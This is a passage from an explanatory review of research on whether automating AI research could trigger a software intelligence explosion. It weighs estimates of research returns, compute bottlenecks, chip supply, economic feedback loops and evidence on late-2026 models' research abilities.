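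The recent productivity gain per point seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give about 4% per point.

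However, the 15% threshold depends on r. If r were 2.1, each point would have to raise research effort by only about 7%, which is less than the reported 9%. If r were 0.4, each point would have to raise it by around 40%. So the conclusion that the loop is currently too weak depends partly on Cunningham and colleagues choosing the threefold estimate of progress over the tenfold one.

### Objections to the data and the equation

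Ho and Whitfill think the data are poor for both effort and progress. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's shortcuts between layers, which come largely from computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and compute leaves out academic research that the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. For progress, they had only an average growth rate over several years, which would hide any speed-up from reasoning models.

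They also doubt that Jones's equation applies to a takeoff. Economists developed it for economies in which research staff and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in a takeoff the number of AI researchers might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. They add that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little, which is a problem for models in which AI researchers grow in number but not in ability.

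Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment to separate the effects of better data from those of better training methods. Another would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets to measure how much their discoveries depend on compute. They also want more tests of whether methods that help small models work on large ones too. Only a few companies can afford such tests at the largest scale, and even good experimental results might be used in a flawed model of AI progress.

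### Progress in data

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, have since tried to separate the effect of data from that of methods. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports that they compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Millidge (2025) had already made a broader claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, covering both the filtering of text for pretraining and the large sums companies spend on data for post-training.

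If data produced most of the gains, past progress may be a poor guide to what AI could achieve by searching for better algorithms. Some of the growth in measured efficiency would then come from buying more data, an input that estimates of r usually leave out. Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time gain, because a laboratory can only remove the bad pages once. Post-training data might be easier to keep producing, and AI could help design the training exercises.

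Patel replies that public datasets improved mainly through better filters and better ways to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in the text's subjects, so an AI that could do their job could continue it. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for the post-training data that companies buy from specialists such as doctors and lawyers, which a study of public pretraining data doesn't cover.

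Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It replies that today's algorithms need that much data, but a software intelligence explosion would produce better ones first. It predicts that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it. This reply assumes that AI can keep finding better algorithms, so it can't show that r is high enough.

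### How soon AI runs out of easy gains

An average r for the whole field may also be too optimistic for AI researchers of a fixed ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI working alone on an optimisation problem may soon reach diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) formalises this idea. For example, a person who can only reach the lower branches of an apple tree picks quickly at first and then has almost nothing left to pick. Ten people of the same height would finish sooner but get no more apples, while a taller person could get some that the others had to leave.

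If AI research works like this, running more copies of the same model will bring less progress than the model's early results suggest. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each new model to find improvements that the previous one couldn't find at all. In Forethought's toy model, by contrast, the acceleration comes from running more copies.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026, measures optimisation ability on NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. People have long competed to make NanoGPT train faster, so there is a strong human record to compare AI with. Si and colleagues also used NanoGPT in their automated search, in which only the strongest of three models kept finding improvements.

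These results fit the apple-picking account, but they come from late-2025 models working on one small program. A single program allows a limited number of improvements, so gains on it will run out sooner than gains in AI research as a whole, where a new design can create new things to optimise. The NanoGPT results are therefore better evidence of how models compare than of how soon AI research in general will slow down.

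### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but he doesn't expect its self-improvement to become self-sustaining. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 10% to 20% of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 60%, using a generous fourfold productivity gain.

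Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's case that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each increase in its ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Naam also argues that accelerating progress will take exponentially more money and compute, and that there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. Smith adds a related estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more research spending. They concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

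The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because the cost of doubling chip density also rose for decades while r was about five. Evidence since September also weakens the claim that nothing has accelerated. METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, and OpenAI's newly published record of pretraining loss shows faster improvement in 2026.

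Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, reaches a similar conclusion to Naam's in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI already makes much of AI research easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but doesn't think this leads to a fast takeoff.

The strongest answer to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger, so measurements from when AI did only part of the research will underestimate it. Cunningham and colleagues make this point, although their calculation puts the loop below the threshold. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Patel expects a sudden change like the one in mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving famous open problems within a few years. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has results that are easy to check, such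 as the loss on unseen text.

This answer gives a good reason to expect AI to take over more of the research, and Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong. But the answer doesn't show that r is above one, and if r is below one, progress would gradually slow even in a fully automated laboratory.

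## Whether computing power for experiments holds research back

A fully automated laboratory would still need chips to test its ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips for experiments stays the same, the gain in research speed depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can readily replace the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. A restaurant with enough kitchen staff can do without a dishwashing machine, because the staff can wash the dishes by hand. A taxi firm with ten cars gains from hiring more drivers only until every car is on the road day and night. In AI research, researchers and computing power are partly substitutes and partly complements. A careful researcher can learn from one well-designed small run what a careless one learns from ten, and can stop a failing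 experiment early, but researchers eventually have to run large tests, which need a lot of computing power.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is constant:

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, and each equals 1 today. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ (rho) is negative if the two inputs are complements and positive if they are substitutes.

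Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and AI labour grows without limit. If ρ is −0.2, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, 0.5, inside the brackets. Raising 0.5 to the power of −5 gives 32, so research can never go more than 32 times as fast as today. There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or positive. At zero, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace. Extra labour helps even more if ρ is positive.

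| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | no ceiling |

Algorithmic efficiency can still make a large jump in a short time if the pace of research has a ceiling. Suppose efficiency is doubling every six months, λ is 1 and β is 0.8, and unlimited AI labour arrives all at once. If research can go at most 32 times as fast as before, efficiency rises 76-fold in about ten and a half months, by which time new ideas are so much harder to find that growth is back to its old rate. If the ceiling is 4 times the earlier pace, efficiency rises less than sixfold in eight months before growth returns to that rate.

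The same formula changes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it into Jones's equation in place of labour and assumed that better algorithms add AI researchers while the compute for experiments stays fixed. In terms of r, their conditions are:

- If ρ is above zero, progress accelerates if r is above one, as it does when research needs only labour.
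- If ρ is zero, r times the weight of labour has to be above one. With equal weights, r has to be above two.
- If ρ is below zero, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

The need for compute makes acceleration much harder even without a ceiling. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* gives compute a weight of two thirds, which cuts the r of 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI to about 0.3. The highest estimate of r in the earlier table, 2.1, would fall to 0.7 with that weight and to just above 1 with equal weights.

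### Opposite estimates from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that minimizes the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and they infer σ from the size of that increase. If compute becomes ten times cheaper by this measure, compute per researcher should rise about threefold if σ is 0.5, tenfold if σ is 1 and a hundredfold if σ is 2.

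They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, and fitted two models to 27 yearly observations. The first model uses the formula unchanged, with raw research compute as K. Its estimate of σ is 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. If that is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

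The other model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of a full run, its cost rises from $10,000 to $1 million when the full run goes from $1 million to $100 million. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments. The top of a rough 95% range for σ is about 0.7. Even at that value, with equal weights on labour and experiments, unlimited labour could speed up research only about sixfold.

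The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than wages. If compute is treated as having become cheaper, the growing share suggests that it is replacing labor, but if it is treated as having become more expensive, the same growth suggests that laboratories can't do without it.

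Neither model is convincing. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The frontier-experiment model has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. The data then show laboratories running the same number of experiments at any price, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

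Whether better algorithms relieve the shortage also depends on the model. Suppose a gain in efficiency halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher and the compute needed for a useful experiment. The same chips then support twice as many of each, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the threshold is again r = 1. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage. They raise what an experiment and the frontier model can achieve by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

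*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on compute mixed. On the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and it is unclear whether they do. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise says the dispute depends on whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that small tests undervalue the Transformer.

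Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive and suggest better ones. A laboratory could give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be worth doing, but measuring ρ precisely this way would be hard. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling only the researchers speeds up research by 41% if ρ is zero and by 40% if ρ is −0.2. No manager could distinguish these, even though adding researchers could speed up research by at most 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and without limit if ρ is zero.

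### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. In a reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, but argues that the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

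He appears to give the most weight to the argument that there are several ways to improve AI and only one of them has to work. A laboratory short of chips could extrapolate from smaller runs, design better experiments, improve scaffolds or collect more data from use, and it would choose whichever route depended least on compute. This is a fair objection to applying one ρ to all research. But each route has to keep producing gains, and some of the improvements that need the least compute, such as faster kernels, can yield only limited gains.

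Davidson also finds such low ceilings on the speedup implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up today's research more than tenfold, which rules out any ρ below about −0.3. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If that is even roughly right, the ceiling must be higher than two or four times. Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, so they are weak evidence about workers who are cleverer or think faster.

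His other reasons concern how economists make their estimates. Most studies cover short periods, in which a firm can't do much with extra workers until it reorganises. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research within days or weeks. The studies also tend to cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by only about a factor of two. A takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude, and as the survey example shows, values of ρ that predict similar results over a doubling can predict vastly different ones over that range.

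Davidson replies that if the objection about near-frontier experiments were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of his note, questioned this, arguing that a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can also spend a hundred times as much on experiments. It could still run, say, 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size for half the cost of the model. Davidson answered that laboratories had probably scaled their training runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a figure for this, so Davidson's argument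 depends on the same missing data.

Another commenter criticised the formula itself. Because it is symmetric, a low ρ also limits what more compute can do for a fixed number of researchers. The compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. With a ρ of −0.4, extra compute should long ago have become nearly useless, and companies should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Davidson found this compelling and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. One reply was that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so some shift towards it was to be expected even if compute and labour are complements. The argument also doesn't apply to the version with near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

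The same commenter argued against the near-frontier version by imagining a company with OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would probably make progress about ten times more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if extra speed and talent helped this much up to the level of today's staff and then stopped helping. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though he thought a sceptic could accept the coincidence. Researchers ask for more compute, which suggests that the present mix of staff and chips is close to the point where chips start to limit research.

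He also raised a limit that the formula leaves out, the time researchers spend waiting for one experiment to finish before they can start the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* covers the wider problem that research can't all be done in parallel. More chips would ease a compute shortage but would not remove this constraint.

Davidson put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, and called the numbers very tentative. He defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. If efficiency has been tripling each year, progress would have to average more than ten times its recent pace, even as ideas got harder to find.

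His range for ρ leaves more room for a bottleneck than he suggests. By the formula, the difference between −0.2 and 0 changes the pace threefold once labour has grown a thousandfold, though he argues that it hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He also gives compute and labour equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8, which is too low for an explosion as he defines it.

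### How fast the supply of chips is growing

All these ceilings assume a fixed number of chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

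The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the chip market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve customers. The research share had been higher in 2024, so research compute grew more slowly than the total. A company can outgrow the chip market by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

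With equal weights on labour and compute and a ρ of −0.5, unlimited labour can speed up research at most fourfold at today's level of compute. This ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If experiment compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the ceiling is ten times today's pace after one year and 25 times after two. Research would then accelerate at the rate chips are added, which suggests a takeoff over years rather than months. If only near-frontier experiments count, more chips help only when laboratories increase the compute for experiments faster than the compute for their training runs.

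Growth in chips also changes the balance between AI labour and compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved faster than raw calculation. Even with unchanged algorithms, the amount of AI labour that a given sum buys is therefore growing faster than the amount of compute it buys for experiments. If the two are complements, a growing share of that labour will be idle while experiments run.

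### When software, chips and investment feed one another

AI could also help increase the supply of chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors that help one another. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software. The economy adds another loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

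Feedback loops that are too weak alone can be strong enough in combination. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of further software progress by 0.9% and the speed of chip progress by 0.2%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the speed of chip progress by 0.9% and of software progress by 0.2%. If only software improves, its growth keeps slowing, because its speed of progress rises by less than its level. If both improve by 1%, the speed of each rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. Burtsev's two laboratories crossed the threshold together in the same way.

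In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that this result also holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Compared with the software-only models, the simulation makes an explosion look more likely but much less abrupt. A six-year takeoff is slow by the usual definition, although in a model with a singularity much of the growth comes near the end.

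Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops to their own model. The strengths of the software loop, the loop that pays for training compute and data, and the loop that pays for research compute have to add up to more than one. They estimate the software loop at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because these loops are slower. The strength of these loops is also hard to measure, since AI's effect on GDP has so far been small compared with its abilities.

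The investment loop already operates within individual companies. Better models bring in revenue, which a company can spend on chips without waiting for the whole economy to grow. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But most of the money laboratories spend still comes from investors, so the loop depends partly on investors' expectations. Delivery times for chips and data centres also limit it.

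The chip loop is slower still, since a round usually takes years. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, with about 200 times the performance for 5.5 times the price after inflation. Cost-effectiveness thus grew about 1.5-fold a year over roughly nine years. Most of the recent growth in computing power has therefore come from buying more chips, and AI would have to speed up chip design a great deal for better chips to contribute as much as investment does now.

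80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the feedback loops outside software may take five to twenty years, compared with a few months for an explosion in algorithms. This difference matters most if software progress alone falls just short of the threshold for sustaining its own acceleration. Software progress would then speed up at first and begin to slow, and further acceleration would have to wait for the next generation of chips or the next data centre.

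### If money or power runs short

The investment loop requires ever larger sums. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to sustain the investment, so that AI research would "run out of GDP".

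A shortage of electricity or local opposition can stop construction even when there is enough money. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had dropped projects worth $85 billion over three years. Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year between the decision to invest and the arrival of the chips. On that assumption, a cluster expected around 2030 from past trends would arrive around 2035.

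Such a slowdown might affect experiments first. Epoch AI points out that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would leave a smaller share for experiments just as each near-frontier experiment came to require more compute. If research needs near-frontier experiments, laboratories would be sustaining the growth of their models by slowing the development of new ideas.

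A shortage of money or power could stop compute from growing, but the chips already running would remain, so the case of fixed compute would apply again. A laboratory could also move chips from customers to research. If OpenAI still divides its compute about equally between the two, this would at most double its research compute, and with a ρ of −0.5 it would raise the ceiling from four times today's pace to eight. OpenAI could do this only once, and would give up the revenue that pays for new chips.

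## Tasks left to people, narrow gains and upper limits

As long as some research tasks need people, a shortage of people can slow research, just as a shortage of chips can. Most of the growth models so far assume that AI already does all the research, or that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves some tasks to people, and lets many weak researchers replace a strong one only within a single task.

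### Two ways for AI to speed up research

Karthik Tadepalli's paper, written at the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks and holds the number of people and chips fixed. AI progress can then speed up research by raising capability or efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency, because higher quality and lower compute use are interchangeable within a task in the paper's model.

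The tasks are complements, so slow work on one holds back the rest. Suppose research consists of writing code and choosing experiments, and AI can only write code. As AI gets more efficient, people can stop writing code and spend all their time choosing experiments. After that, further gains in AI coding hardly help. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly end up limiting overall progress.

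With unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed this limit:

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero and AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can put ten times as much work into the remaining 10%, so research effort rises at most tenfold. If σ is higher, plentiful AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, from an economic model by Epoch AI. The table uses his formula with that value to show research effort as a multiple of what people achieve alone.

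| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 130,000 |

Gains level off if AI improves only in efficiency or only in capability. As the top row shows, if AI can do half the tasks, raising AI labour from ten times human labour to any amount speeds up research by less than 40%. With AI labour held at ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

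Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires every doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the limit set by the tasks left to people. In the notation of Jones's equation, the conditions are λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β, where a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. AI never has to take over the last task in this model, as long as that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

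Tadepalli combines four estimates to put the efficiency gain at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of research produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of one.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and uses METR's time horizon as that length. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. He gets returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, after removing the growth that came from more training compute.

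Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

Tadepalli's returns on efficiency would fall to 0.8 if experiment compute were counted as well as people, as in the estimate for OpenAI. His result for capability depends on very few long tasks, since only 15 took people more than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours. People may also keep doing some tasks for reasons other than length. For example, choosing between two experiments might take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming. If so, the time horizon will overstate how quickly AI takes over research.

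### What AI does well and badly in late 2026

AI is strongest when somebody else has set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These numbers depend on how slow the starting code is, and they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

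People working with AI also benefit from newer models on this kind of task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

AI can also run a whole project if people define it well. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and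 the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

AI does much worse when the task is to find a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, even though the models had used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This result covers only one technique, so it can't show how often AI would fail on others, but a loop without people would have to produce inventions of this kind.

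*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a similar result from a study that used research questions from unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the agents. The agents did well at engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which leaves out some abilities self-improvement needs.

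### Whose next step is better?

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, tries to measure research judgement directly. It uses real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Favaro and Clark picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better.

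Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Favaro and Clark chose the moments because the human decision was poor, so the 64% is weaker evidence than the rise, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

They also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's answers. It also shows how much the result depends on which moments are tested. If every decision were one of these two kinds, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview too, the model would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were poor. So AI could already be useful as a second opinion when a project is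 going wrong, even if it is not ready to run the project.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which includes designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) held the models to the same standards as human staff and made them gather context and use tools themselves. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks, and that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

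*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

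The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness for a self-improvement loop because it depends on selecting the better candidates. Epoch is a research group and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to work inside an AI laboratory. But the best average rose by 17 points in about a month, and if the tasks and grading stayed the same between the two rounds, the remaining gap may not last long.

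Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never acquires good judgement. On this view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did that work, people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions, which is a small share of the total. If that share is 5%, then by Amdahl's law each person could direct up to twenty times as much research. Anthropic calls the result "compounding acceleration", but compounding doesn't follow if the 5% never shrinks, because research effort would then have a fixed upper limit and the boost would be temporary. Anthropic has already met a limit of this kind, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

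### When only some abilities accelerate

AI could also improve quickly at the work that advances its own development while improving slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities narrow if they help find better algorithms and broad if they raise the output of the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for algorithmic progress to accelerate. For example, an AI might become far better at speeding up training code without getting any better at running a hospital.

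Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further algorithmic progress by 1.2%. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.2 is above one. Suppose also that the response of broad abilities to efficiency falls by 0.3% for every 1% rise in efficiency. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, broad abilities accelerate if the two numbers add up to more than one. Here the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so broad abilities would keep improving at a slowing rate while algorithmic progress sped up.

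This could happen if laboratories already have enough data for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but lack the data it needs for other practical work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that even with unlimited effective compute, AI trained by current methods might not do well at work that no program can grade. Efficiency in the model could then grow without limit while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

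The line between narrow and broad acceleration is blurry. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to also cover much of mathematics and programming, because answers in both are easy to check. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but could spread. An AI optimizing only for benchmark results might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning during use, which would help with almost any work.

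A narrow acceleration would count as a hard takeoff if it made AI far better than people at AI research as a whole, even if little changed at first in hospitals or on building sites. An acceleration confined to optimising code would not count, because research also includes deciding what to work on. So far, the evidence from 2026 fits this more confined kind better. The main reason to doubt that it would stay confined is that gains in one task could spill over into others.

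### Growth spurts

Even within AI development, AI will probably help with some parts more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because the parts AI doesn't improve increasingly limit the overall pace.

Take two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A is given by:

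1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

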